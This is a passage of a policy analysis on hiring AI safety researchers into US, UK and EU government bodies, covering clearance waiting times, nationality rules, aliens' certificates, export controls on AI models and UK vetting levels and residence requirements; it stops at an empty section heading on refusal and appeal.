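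Officials used to reinvestigate cleared employees every few years. Under continuous vetting, they now run automated checks on criminal, financial and other records, and look into anything that comes up. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. A researcher who gets into debt or is arrested in her second year at CAISI may therefore hear from security officials within weeks.

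The change has created its own backlog. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of pending cases that needed an investigator to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. The same investigators handle new applicants, so recruits could also wait longer.

### How long it takes

There isn't a single official waiting time. The Performance Accountability Council reports averages across government for each quarter, the latest of which covers April to June 2026. DCSA separately reports times for contractors in the defense industry, which ClearanceJobs published after a summer meeting of a government and industry advisory committee. In days, they are:

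| | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision, all government (Performance Accountability Council) | 11 | 24 |
| Investigation alone, all cases (Performance Accountability Council) | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, all government, projected (Performance Accountability Council) | 82 | 146 |
| Whole process, defense contractors (ClearanceJobs) | 197 | 243 |

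The two averages for the whole process differ so much partly because they cover different people. As ClearanceJobs (2026) pointed out in June, the government-wide average includes a very large number of new military recruits, many of whom are presumably 19-year-olds with short histories. That average also seems to leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which the contractor average includes. A civilian recruit at CAISI doesn't fit exactly into either group, but five to eight months for a Top Secret clearance seems a reasonable guess. Someone with foreign relatives should expect a longer wait.

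For contractors, deciding whether to grant a clearance now takes longer than the investigation. A Top Secret case takes 97 days to investigate and another 126 to adjudicate, so hiring more investigators would help less than one might expect.

The official numbers may also be unreliable. The council's main report lists 67 days for the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations, but its supplement for the same quarter lists 60. In a 2023 review of seven intelligence organizations, inspectors found that several did not record or report their clearance times accurately, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

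A preliminary determination lets recruits start work before the final decision, once officials have checked their forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. About 80% of workers start this way, according to the council, though only about half of agencies supplied data. At CAISI, this could let a researcher start unclassified work in under a month.

An interim clearance allows more access, and fewer people get one. Executive Order 12968 lets an agency grant temporary access to particular kinds of classified information during the investigation if the work can't wait. The agency can withdraw that access as soon as something worrying turns up. An interim clearance normally doesn't give access to compartmented intelligence. Agencies decide whether to grant one after a quick review of the file, so a researcher with parents in China will probably have to wait for the full investigation.

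### Which CAISI work needs a clearance

CAISI's job notices give the best public evidence. NIST advertised for a specialist to bring knowledge of real hacking operations into the center's tests of cyber offense. Applicants "must possess a current TS/SCI clearance" because the duties require immediate access to classified intelligence. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* sets the same condition. The biologist would design tests and represent the team in working groups with other agencies, and much of the classified material may come through those groups.

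Requiring a current clearance excludes far more people than requiring new hires to obtain one would. An American who has spent ten years at Google DeepMind and has no foreign relatives, debts or drug history still can't apply unless an earlier job got her cleared, however quickly DCSA could investigate her. The notices favor people from the military, intelligence agencies, national laboratories and defense contractors, along with lab employees who have worked on classified contracts. The requirement rules out most candidates, even though NIST issued both notices under a special hiring authority for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates".

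It doesn't have to write notices this way. In another notice, for a post that may not be at CAISI, NIST required only that the recruit be able to "obtain and maintain" a TS/SCI clearance. An uncleared researcher can apply for a job on those terms, start on unclassified work if she passes the preliminary checks, and begin classified work when her clearance is granted. The drawback is that CAISI might wait eight months and then learn that she has been denied clearance. That is a serious objection if the team needs someone to read intelligence reports right away, but a weaker one for a post that can last up to four years.

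Other CAISI work appears to need no clearance. In February 2026 the center sought engineers to study how attackers can hijack AI agents, poison their training data or get around their safeguards. A copy of NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The full notice from NIST has no clearance requirement. It calls for experience in building or attacking AI systems, which is close to what frontier lab researchers do. Recruits still have to pass a drug test and file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting. They may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which they lose the job unless officials certify that keeping them is in the public interest.

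The center can also get classified work done by people it doesn't employ. In November 2024 its predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, and they can take part in the center's tests and give feedback on them. That month NIST (2026) announced agreements with AI developers that support testing in classified environments. Developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do.

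This lets cleared and uncleared staff divide the work. An uncleared engineer at CAISI can build and debug a test using public material, and a cleared colleague at the NSA or the Energy Department can run it again with classified data. The arrangement works less well when the engineer needs to know why the second run went wrong, since the answer may be classified and the people who understand the models best would then have to guess about the most serious results.

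### More demand for cleared staff

Executive Order 14409 will probably make that problem more common because its cyber benchmarks are classified. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted.

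The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the benchmarking with the Treasury, so they now need some of the same experts as CAISI. CISA already had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Not all of them will work on AI, and CISA was rebuilding after job cuts the year before, so the order can't explain the whole queue. But clearing anyone takes much longer than 30 days, so the evaluators have to be in place before a model arrives.

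The order also directs OPM to expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program. This may bring in more applicants, but it does not speed up their clearances.

Labs will want cleared employees too. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor (2026) warned that developers may get limited insight into how the government evaluates their models and limited means to challenge a designation. A company with cleared staff has some chance of discussing the results, so it has good reason to keep those employees, and it can pay them much more than $197,200.

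The number of extra posts this requires is unknown. The order has no staffing targets, and the administration reportedly finalized the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

In October the president announced another body, an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, so it will presumably do much of its work with classified material and draw on the same small group of people who have both TS/SCI access and experience with frontier models. Clayton also sets clearance policy across the government. If the task force runs short of researchers, he is unusually well placed to help, for example by having agencies process AI specialists first.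 There is no public sign yet that he plans to.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Export controls can cut off a noncitizen's access even to unclassified models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported that the department's letter required a license to send the models abroad or to give any foreign person in the United States access to them. Officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards.

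Export law can apply to people inside the US because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to her home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, discussed what it meant for companies with foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive banned use of the models by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic switched the models off for every customer because it saw no other way to comply immediately. It also disputed the reason for the ban, describing the weakness as narrow and the flaws it exposed as minor ones that other public models could find.

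It is unclear whether the ban covered green card holders. US export rules usually define "foreign person" to exclude permanent residents, but Anthropic's phrase, "any foreign national", would ordinarily include them. A company reading the letter on a Friday evening, with penalties for getting it wrong, had good reason to assume that green card holders were covered.

The episode adds a risk for institutes that vetting can't remove. A British engineer who had helped build Fable 5 and passed every background check would still have needed a license to use it. Foreign governments needed one too. UK AISI had tested Fable before the launch, but under the directive its staff in London could no longer use the model without a license. The models became available again on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, but the Commerce Department still has the power it used to restrict them.

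## Nationality rules for UK civil servants and EU AI Office staff

Britain also restricts government jobs by nationality. Canadians and Indians can take most civil service jobs, but American and Chinese nationals ordinarily can't take any. These rules come mostly from the history of the British Empire and have little to do with which countries Britain trusts today, since the United States is its closest intelligence partner. The European Union's AI Office has a simpler rule, which favors citizens of the 27 member states.

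### Who can take which post

The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* contains the Civil Service Nationality Rules, last reviewed in August 2023. The rules begin with a general ban on employing "aliens", meaning anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen or a British protected person (a rare status left over from the empire).

The rules also divide posts into two kinds. Only UK nationals can hold a reserved post, because the government believes the work calls for special allegiance to the Crown. All other posts are non-reserved, and they make up about 75% of the civil service, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment*. For someone who already has the right to work in Britain, the rules come out like this:

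| Applicant | Non-reserved post | Reserved post |
|---|---|---|
| UK national | Yes | Yes, though a department may add conditions |
| Irish citizen | Yes | No |
| Commonwealth citizen, such as a Canadian or Indian | Yes | No |
| EU, Norwegian, Icelandic, Liechtenstein or Swiss national with pre-2021 residence rights | Yes | No |
| The same nationals without those rights | Only with a certificate | No |
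| Most others, such as an American or Chinese national | Only with a certificate | No |

Before Brexit, EU nationals could apply for any non-reserved UK civil service post. Since January 2021 they have normally needed status under the EU Settlement Scheme, which mainly protects people who were living in Britain before the end of 2020. A French researcher who joined Google DeepMind in London in 2018 probably has that status, but one who moved there in 2024 probably doesn't and so faces the same restrictions as an American. Some Turkish workers with older residence rights can also apply.

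Long residence alone is not enough. UK AISI's careers page is too broad in listing indefinite leave to remain, the British counterpart of a green card, among the ways to meet the nationality requirements. When an MP asked about opening the civil service to everyone with indefinite leave, the Cabinet Office replied that there were routes for Commonwealth and European nationals who hold it, according to Parallel Parliament. An American with ordinary indefinite leave still needs a certificate, however long she has had it. If she has status under the settlement scheme, for instance through marriage to a French citizen who has it, she is still an alien but can take a non-reserved post without a certificate. Marriage to a British citizen doesn't generally exempt her.

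A second nationality often helps, because an applicant for an ordinary post needs only one qualifying nationality. An American with a grandparent born in Ireland can usually claim Irish citizenship, which satisfies the nationality rules and lets her work in Britain without a visa. Many people from Hong Kong hold British National (Overseas) status, which counts as Commonwealth citizenship, so a researcher from Hong Kong may qualify when one from Shanghai does not.

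### Which posts the government can reserve

Every post in MI5, MI6 and GCHQ is reserved for UK nationals. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so a Canadian at UK AISI can work with its staff but can't transfer there.

Elsewhere, a minister can reserve a post only if it falls into one of the categories in the law and the minister considers that a UK national needs to hold it. The categories most relevant to AI testing cover posts with access to:

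- intelligence that comes directly or indirectly from the security and intelligence services
- other information whose disclosure or misuse might damage national security
- other information whose disclosure or misuse might harm the interests of the United Kingdom or the safety of its citizens

The last category is very broad. A working method for getting an unreleased model to help with a chemical weapon would surely count, and UK AISI's staff look for such methods. But the category only permits the minister to reserve the post and doesn't require it.

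In practice, the government has left some very sensitive jobs open to people who are not British. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* notice invited applications to lead the institute from Irish and Commonwealth citizens and from Europeans with the right status. The successful candidate had to pass a Security Check. The director leads the institute's dealings with the national security community and, with the chief research officer, runs an organization of about 200 people. In the US, by contrast, Commerce Department policy would keep a noncitizen from running CAISI.

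Under the notice, an Australian could apply to lead Britain's work with the American government on AI security, but an American with no other nationality or European status could not.

### Why Canadians qualify and Americans don't

The oldest part of the ban is in the *Act of Settlement (1700)*. Parliament was arranging for the crown to pass to a German family, the House of Hanover, and wanted to limit what a foreign king could do. Evidently worried that a German king would give the best jobs to Germans, it barred people born outside England, Scotland, Ireland and their dominions from Parliament, the Privy Council and "any Office or Place of Trust".

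This rule did not bar people born in the colonies. Parliament later replaced the birthplace test with a nationality test, and in 1948 it lifted the bar for Irish citizens and British subjects. "British subject" then included the citizens of Canada, India and the other Commonwealth countries. India became a republic two years later but stayed in the Commonwealth, so its citizens remained eligible. Americans had been barred since the United States became independent.

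After the First World War, Parliament added a second ban with the Aliens Restriction (Amendment) Act 1919, which barred aliens from appointment to any office or place in the civil service. In the Second World War, Defence Regulation 60D let departments employ an alien temporarily if the Treasury agreed, the person had special qualifications or experience, and suitable British subjects were not readily available. Hansard's *HC Deb 20 June 1955 vol 542 cc1061-78* (1955) contains the text. Some civil servants still depended on this regulation ten years after the war, so ministers asked Parliament to replace it with a permanent law.

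The *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* kept the general ban on aliens in the civil service but created exceptions, which now cover suitable posts abroad, Europeans with the right status, and people with a certificate from a minister.

The UK's rules for Commonwealth citizens became stricter in the 1990s. In 1991 the government opened non-reserved posts to nationals of other European Community countries. In 1996, facing a possible challenge in the European Court of Justice, it amended the civil service management code to treat Irish and Commonwealth citizens the same way, excluding them from reserved posts. A minister could therefore let Canadians into reserved posts by amending the code again, but repealing the general ban on Americans would take an act of Parliament.

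In 2004 the Labour MP Andrew Dismore proposed opening every civil service post to people of any nationality, except for roughly 10% that ministers would reserve. He told the Commons that the existing rules completely excluded about 850,000 working-age residents (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 May 2004 vol 421 cc588-611*). Under those rules, the American widow of a British victim of the September 11 attacks couldn't take even a junior post, and an official who hired her by mistake would commit a crime. Eric Forth, a Conservative, replied that foreigners who felt loyal to Britain could become British, and that a time of terrorism was the wrong moment to let more of them into government.

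Dismore's bill did not become law. A similar attempt in the 2008–09 session, described on the UK Parliament's *Crown Employment (Nationality) Bill* page, also failed to lift the ban.

### How the certificate works

The certificate, which officials call an aliens' certificate, is the main way for a department to employ an American or Chinese researcher in Britain as a civil servant. There are two kinds, with different tests:

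- An individual certificate covers one named person in a specified job. The minister must find either that no suitably qualified UK national is available, or that the person has exceptional qualifications or experience for the work.
- A general certificate covers aliens in a particular service or class of work. The minister must find that suitably qualified UK nationals are not readily available, or that there are not enough of them.

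Because the first test uses the word "or", meeting either condition is enough. The wartime regulation required both special qualifications and a lack of British candidates, and the US exception for competitive posts still depends on finding no qualified citizen. If a British applicant with a good doctorate and an American who has spent four years training frontier models both apply to UK AISI for a job building tests of AI agents, the institute can hire the American if the minister accepts that her experience is exceptional, even though the British applicant could do the job. CAISI would have to turn away a French researcher with the same experience if a qualified American had applied for the post.

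With a general certificate, the institute would not have to make a new case for every recruit. But exceptional ability is not a ground for granting one, so the institute would have to show a shortage of British candidates.

Under the 1955 Act, the responsible minister issues the certificate with the Treasury's consent. Under the current rules, the Minister for the Civil Service, a title the prime minister holds, gives that consent instead. Because UK AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which administers the nationality rules, a certificate for one of its researchers no longer needs agreement between two departments. This could make the process quicker, but it also removes an outside check.

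A certificate lasts five years. The minister can then issue another, but only if one of the original grounds still applies. While the researcher holds a certificate, her appointment is conditional, but her department can make it permanent if she becomes British. The Cabinet Office rules bar aliens from reserved posts under all circumstances, so a certificate wouldn't make her eligible for one.

The government must give Parliament a yearly list of the certificates in force and the number of people employed under them. When ministers proposed this in 1955, part of the aim was to protect domestic workers, as with the American pay restriction. The House of Lords heard that Britain was glad to employ some aliens while work was plentiful, but that Parliament would want to keep a close eye on them if unemployment rose (Hansard, *HL Deb 25 October 1955 vol 194 cc8-12*).

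Departments used to issue very few certificates. Dismore said only 47 people were working under them in 2002–03, including 33 at the Ministry of Defence. That number is more than 20 years old, and a body that recruits worldwide for scarce technical skills has much more reason to use certificates.

### What UK AISI's job notices offer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still invites people of any nationality to apply for some research jobs. Its *Misuse Red Team* notice, with a deadline of September 30, 2026, says the institute "may be able to offer roles" to applicants of "any nationality or background" and encourages them to apply even if they don't meet the standard requirements.

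The job is fairly sensitive. The team attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing frontier models and shares the results with the developers and British officials. Its members will learn ways to defeat those safeguards before the companies have fixed them. UK AISI evidently thinks it can manage that risk by checking individuals, without excluding whole nationalities.

The notice does not state the legal basis for hiring people outside the standard rules. For an American civil servant in London with no second nationality or European status, it is almost certainly a certificate, because neither of the other exceptions in the 1955 Act would apply. The Cabinet Office has also cited "exemption certificates" as the existing route for roles that need someone from outside the rules. The notice's phrase "may be able to" is consistent with a decision that a minister still has to make.

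A certificate would also explain why UK AISI can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles but applies the standard rules to other roles. It is plausible that no available British applicant can match someone who has trained frontier models, or that such a person has exceptional experience. Either argument would be much harder to make for a strategy adviser or an office manager, because London has many of both.

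Not every technical job comes with this offer. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* notice, in a copy from April 2026, advertised research posts at £85,000 to £135,000 but applied the standard nationality list. It also ruled out visa sponsorship, stating that the department had a sponsor's license but could not use it for this campaign. An American who saw only this notice would reasonably conclude that UK AISI couldn't hire her, although a later notice might have been open to her.

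The two notices may differ because UK AISI recruits in more than one way. The April notice included a promise of selection on merit through fair and open competition, the normal civil service procedure. The red team notice has no such promise, and UK AISI is allowed to make some appointments without following that procedure. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI got this permission. In 2024 the institute told the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

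The Civil Service Commission can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. It gave UK AISI "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of specialists for fixed periods, as long as it put them through technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored the results and then raised the limit.

This permission lets UK AISI hire people without open competition, but it does not exempt them from the nationality rules. An American hired this way still needs a certificate, while a Canadian does not.

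### How many people this involves

Visa figures give a rough idea of the scale. UK AISI's former department had 55 staff on visas that allowed them to work, according to a March ministerial answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). According to a February answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), 18 civil servants were on the Skilled Worker visa, the main route for sponsored employees, and seven more were having their sponsorship moved from the Cabinet Office. The February figure excluded contractors and people on loan from other employers.

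These numbers cover the whole department, and some of the 55 were presumably Commonwealth citizens, who need a visa but no certificate. The Cabinet Office had 39 civil servants on Skilled Worker visas. In March a minister listed their countries of origin as Australia, India, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026). All six are in the Commonwealth. UK AISI therefore probably employs at most a few dozen researchers under certificates, and perhaps far fewer. The yearly list for Parliament is the right place to check this estimate.

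In November 2025 a minister cited UK AISI's visa and relocation help for frontier researchers as evidence that Britain welcomes AI talent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025). Some MPs, however, want departments to sponsor fewer visas. In Hansard's *Civil Service Visa Sponsorship* (2026), the Conservative MP Blake Stephenson argued that public bodies should sponsor visas only for "truly world-class talent". A researcher who has built frontier models would presumably qualify, so a stricter policy might not affect UK AISI's technical hiring.

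A recruit from abroad may have more trouble with vetting. The red team notice states a "strong preference" for people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. An American who has just left a lab in San Francisco could get a certificate and still be at a disadvantage.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, it is a regulator that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It therefore needs people who can tell whether a developer's account of its own model is true. It has recruited many of its technical specialists as contract staff on fixed terms.

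EU contract staff must be nationals of a member state under Article 82 of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, unless the authority that signs their contracts makes an exception. Similar rules apply to temporary staff and permanent officials. Where a person lives doesn't affect whether she meets the requirement. A Romanian who has worked in California for ten years qualifies, while an Indian who has lived in Brussels for that long would need an exception or citizenship of a member state.

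British researchers have not met this requirement since Brexit, so a British engineer at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could work for UK AISI but would need an exception to join the AI Office. Irish, Cypriot and Maltese citizens are the best placed, because they are EU citizens and also qualify for non-reserved posts in Britain.

On paper, the EU's exception is the easiest of the three to use. Article 82 does not require the Commission to show that no EU citizen is available or that the recruit is exceptional, and it has no five-year limit like the one on a British certificate. The Commission could in principle hire an American safety researcher simply because she was the best applicant.

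The clearest evidence that the Commission will make exceptions to its nationality rule comes from Brexit. In 2018 it decided that British officials would not generally have to resign when the UK left the EU, and it promised to be generous with exceptions for British contract and temporary staff. But those people already worked there and had met the rule when they joined. Keeping an experienced colleague is much easier to defend than choosing an American over an EU citizen for a new post, so a lab researcher without an EU passport can't count on the same generosity.

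## UK vetting levels and residence requirements

A researcher who satisfies the nationality rules, through a Commonwealth passport or a minister's certificate, still has to pass background checks before UK AISI can employ her. Unlike the United States, Britain doesn't generally limit clearances to its own citizens, and UK AISI has invited people of any nationality to apply for jobs that might require top secret access. Where an applicant has lived matters more than her nationality, because vetting officers rely heavily on British records. A British-born researcher who has spent the last six years in San Francisco barely appears in them.

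### From BPSS to DV

The department responsible for a post chooses its vetting level, according to the government's guide, *National security vetting*.

Everyone who works in or for the government must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a pre-employment check that is not formally a clearance. The employer confirms the recruit's identity, right to work and recent employment history, and checks for unspent criminal convictions (those the law still lets employers ask about). Passing gives access to material marked OFFICIAL, the lowest of Britain's three classifications. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) also allows a security team to grant supervised access to SECRET material in exceptional cases, but not to TOP SECRET material or anything another country classifies as CONFIDENTIAL or higher. A UK AISI researcher with only BPSS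 therefore couldn't read the results of a classified American test.

The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire and a search of spent convictions, the employer's own files and the records of MI5, the domestic security service. It covers people who work near public figures at risk of attack, enter certain sensitive sites unescorted, or handle information useful to terrorists. It doesn't give regular access to SECRET material. UK AISI would understandably want this check, because its researchers work in a government building in Whitehall and some of them look for ways to make a model help with a weapon.

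The Security Check (SC) adds a check of credit history. It allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. Officials interview the applicant only in exceptional cases, such as when MI5 recommends it. A department can also request SC for someone who couldn't make reasonable career progress without it, so UK AISI could put a researcher through SC even if their first project was unclassified.

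Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material, or any access to TOP SECRET codeword material, which the government restricts further. An investigating officer interviews the applicant in detail and then talks to her referees. Officials also review her assets, debts, income and spending, and take her partner's into account. An applicant who holds shares in a frontier lab, and whose partner does too, should expect questions about both holdings.

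The government has recently added some levels, though few of them matter for AI researchers. In the current guide, Level 1B has the same checks and purposes as CTC. The Accreditation Check, which became a clearance in January 2022, is for airport and airline workers. Enhanced versions of SC and DV are for a small number of specified posts. Enhanced SC includes a detailed interview and a questionnaire about internet use, and one of its purposes is access to SECRET codeword material. A UK AISI researcher who worked closely with GCHQ on cyberattacks might conceivably need it.

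Departments must review a CTC or SC clearance after ten years and a DV clearance after seven, with shorter limits for some contractors. They can review a clearance sooner if they have concerns.

### Who makes the decision

Employers run BPSS themselves or pay a supplier to. For CTC and above, UK Security Vetting (UKSV), which has been part of the Cabinet Office, makes the inquiries. The employing department remains accountable for the appointment and the risk, as a minister told MPs in an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026).

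At the end of a case, UKSV's vetting officer fills in a form with a brief assessment, a recommendation and two sets of red, amber or green ratings, according to the government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026). MPs wanted to know how the Foreign Office had come to clear Mandelson, who had been Britain's ambassador to Washington. The Cabinet Office's most senior official defended an arrangement under which UKSV only made recommendations to the Foreign Office, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the evidence (2026). UKSV may have more say in other departments.

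On April 17, 2026, the government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule UKSV, and it later extended the suspension to every department, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). The prime minister also asked Sir Adrian Fulford to review the vetting system. In May a minister promised to publish a summary of Fulford's findings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

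The suspension could affect UK AISI more than most employers. If UKSV advises against a researcher because of her foreign ties, her department might reasonably decide that her very rare skill is worth the risk, but it can't act on that judgment while the suspension lasts.

### How many years in Britain

Applicants should "normally" have three years of UK residence for CTC, five for SC and ten for DV, according to the Home Office's *Security Checks* page. In July 2025, a minister also gave three years as the recommended period for CTC, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

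The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes residence requirements that differ from these figures and from each other. Its careers page lists a shorter period for both CTC and SC. Its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* notice, for jobs that closed to applications in March 2026, lists a shorter period for DV as well. But its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice, from July, lists the normal five years for SC.

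| Years of UK residence | CTC | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| AI Security Institute, careers page | 2 or more | 2 or more | 10 or more |
| AISI, agentic risk notice | Not listed | 2 | About 5 |
| AISI, security engineer notice | Not listed | 5 | Not listed |

An engineer who has lived in London for three years would be eligible for SC according to the careers page, but two years short according to the July notice. UK AISI may have persuaded UKSV to accept shorter periods for some of its recruits, or some of these figures may be wrong. The July notice refers applicants to the government's guide for more detail on eligibility, but the guide gives no residence figures. Applicants would be sensible to ask the institute before ruling themselves out.

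### Coming home from California

Suppose a British engineer leaves a frontier lab in San Francisco after six years and moves back to London in January 2027. No nationality rule bars her, and she can even apply for reserved posts.

BPSS will take her longer than it takes most people. Anyone who has lived abroad for six months or more in the last three years has to supply extra evidence, such as proof of their foreign address or references from their employer there. British criminal records agencies can't see foreign records, so she will probably need an American police certificate too. She can collect most of this evidence before she flies home.

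She can't speed up the residence requirements. Under the usual figures, she becomes eligible for CTC in January 2030, SC in January 2032 and DV in January 2037. An Indian colleague who has lived in London since 2016 meets all three requirements today. He can't take a reserved post, but he is easier to hire for any other job that needs clearance soon.

The government says it requires UK residence because vetting officers need enough of a record to check. Officers can learn a fair amount from police, MI5 and credit agency files about someone who has lived in Manchester for ten years. If the same searches find nothing on an engineer who has been living in San Francisco, that may only mean she was abroad. In July 2025, a minister was asked about British citizens who had lived abroad and offered them no exemption.

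This is a good reason to want records, but a weaker reason to count only years in Britain. The published periods don't distinguish six years in California from six years in Shanghai. American police forces, banks and employers keep good records, and the United States is Britain's closest intelligence partner, so officials could presumably find out a lot about the engineer if they asked. UKSV does consider the country when it assesses a person's foreign ties. In *Vetting explained*, it tells applicants that it may ask about residence and connections overseas, especially in countries with which Britain has "more challenging relationships". That should help someone returning from California, but only after UKSV has accepted her case.

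### When a shorter period is enough

The Home Office tells applicants that a lack of UK residence does not necessarily bar them from clearance. For BPSS, an employer can take on someone with limited residence if it manages the risk.

Employers outside the institute give some idea of how exceptions work at higher levels. The *Nationality & Security* page of Babcock, a large defense contractor, says a business case to UKSV may make up for missing years, for example after a year abroad at university or military service overseas. An advert for a vetting job reposted by Jobijoba encourages applications from people who have lived abroad for more than six months of the required period. It says they will be assessed individually, but some applications may not be able to go forward.

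The engineer's six years at an American lab leave a much bigger gap in her UK residence than a year at a foreign university would, and unlike a soldier posted overseas, she had no British employer who can confirm where she was. UK AISI could still make a decent case for her. Her old lab can confirm her job and dates, she will have American tax and bank records, and former colleagues now at the institute may be able to vouch for her. The institute could add that hardly anyone else can do the work, which gives officials a reason to spend time on a difficult case, though it doesn't make her any more trustworthy.

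### What UK AISI asks for

The institute's recent notices set different levels for different jobs:

- For research on the Misuse Red Team, recruits must pass BPSS before appointment, and the AI Security Institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for CTC. Its *Expression of Interest* notice for the Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team has the same wording.
- For the agentic risk team, which studies how people could lose control of AI agents, AISI prefers people eligible for SC and may also put them through DV. The team draws on expertise from the national security community.
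- For security engineers, AISI makes the appointment conditional on SC. It sponsors the application, so recruits don't need an existing clearance.

Red team researchers, who break models' safeguards, need less vetting than the people who maintain the institute's computers. A researcher might see a few models and attack methods, while a security engineer helps build the controls that protect all of them. The engineer would therefore be better placed to steal an unreleased model and hide the theft.

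UK AISI prefers, but does not require, candidates to be eligible for Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance, so it can appoint a researcher who arrived from San Francisco last month. However, it could decide that two or three years is too long to wait for that researcher to become eligible.

### Starting work before vetting is finished

New staff in most of the research jobs can almost certainly start after passing BPSS. UK AISI requires only BPSS before appointment to these posts, and a recruit who is not yet eligible for CTC could hardly have passed CTC by her first day. Employment and clearance are also separate decisions under the government's BPSS policy. Officials must confirm a recruit's identity and right to work before sending her case to UKSV, but they can finish the employment and criminal record checks while UKSV works on it.

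She could then start on research the institute plans to publish, and probably on confidential tests of unreleased models. She could not do work that needs regular access to SECRET material until her SC clearance was granted.

Security engineers don't have this option, at least according to the July notice, because their appointment depends on SC. Other departments can be stricter. The Home Office requires people from outside the civil service to pass the security check for their role before they start, and advises applicants not to resign from their current jobs until they have a formal offer. That is good advice for lab researchers too, because a department's first offer is only provisional under the BPSS policy, and someone who left OpenAI after receiving one could end up with neither job.

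### How long UKSV takes

UKSV performed badly a few years ago. The government formed it in January 2017 by merging the separate vetting services of the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office. By January 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had investigated security vetting twice. Its *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) reports that UKSV completed only 7% of DV cases within its 95-day target in April 2022. This rose to 54% by November, after UKSV introduced a plan to stabilize its work. In a summary, the auditors warned that the delays could stop departments from making progress on their work, including on national security.

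It is hard to know how much has changed since then. In November 2025 an MP asked for the average processing time at each level, and the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that UKSV was meeting its performance targets for every type of clearance (Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025)). He gave much the same reply to a question about the number of unfinished cases (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)). In April 2026 he repeated that UKSV was meeting its targets and said that detailed performance data could reveal "the operational thresholds of our security safeguards" (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)).

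UKSV has probably improved, since ministers would be taking a risk if they told Parliament it was meeting targets that it was still missing. But UKSV agrees these targets with the departments it serves and reviews them regularly, so they may differ from the ones the auditors used. The security argument for withholding averages is fairly weak. The United States publishes its average clearance times every quarter, and a spy would learn very little from knowing that a typical SC case took, say, 30 days.

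UK AISI is too small to have much effect on the vetting queue. From 2018–19 until the audit, UKSV received an average of 164,700 CTC and SC cases and 17,900 DV cases a year, according to the National Audit Office. If all of the institute's roughly 200 people applied in the same year, they would make up about 0.1% of that annual caseload.

The institute can at least make sure its own applications are in good order. The *National Security Vetting Manager* notice from DSIT, the institute's former parent department, advertised a post that would work mainly with UK AISI, "progressing cases as quickly and effectively as possible". Someone in that job could save a lot of time. According to UKSV's undated *Security Clearance Applicant eBook*, 80% of applications have missing or incorrect data, and 56% of cases include unsuitable referees or wrong contact details. A researcher whose friends and former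 managers are all in California, eight time zones away, should choose her referees carefully and warn them to expect a call.

### Refusal, appeal and moving between departments

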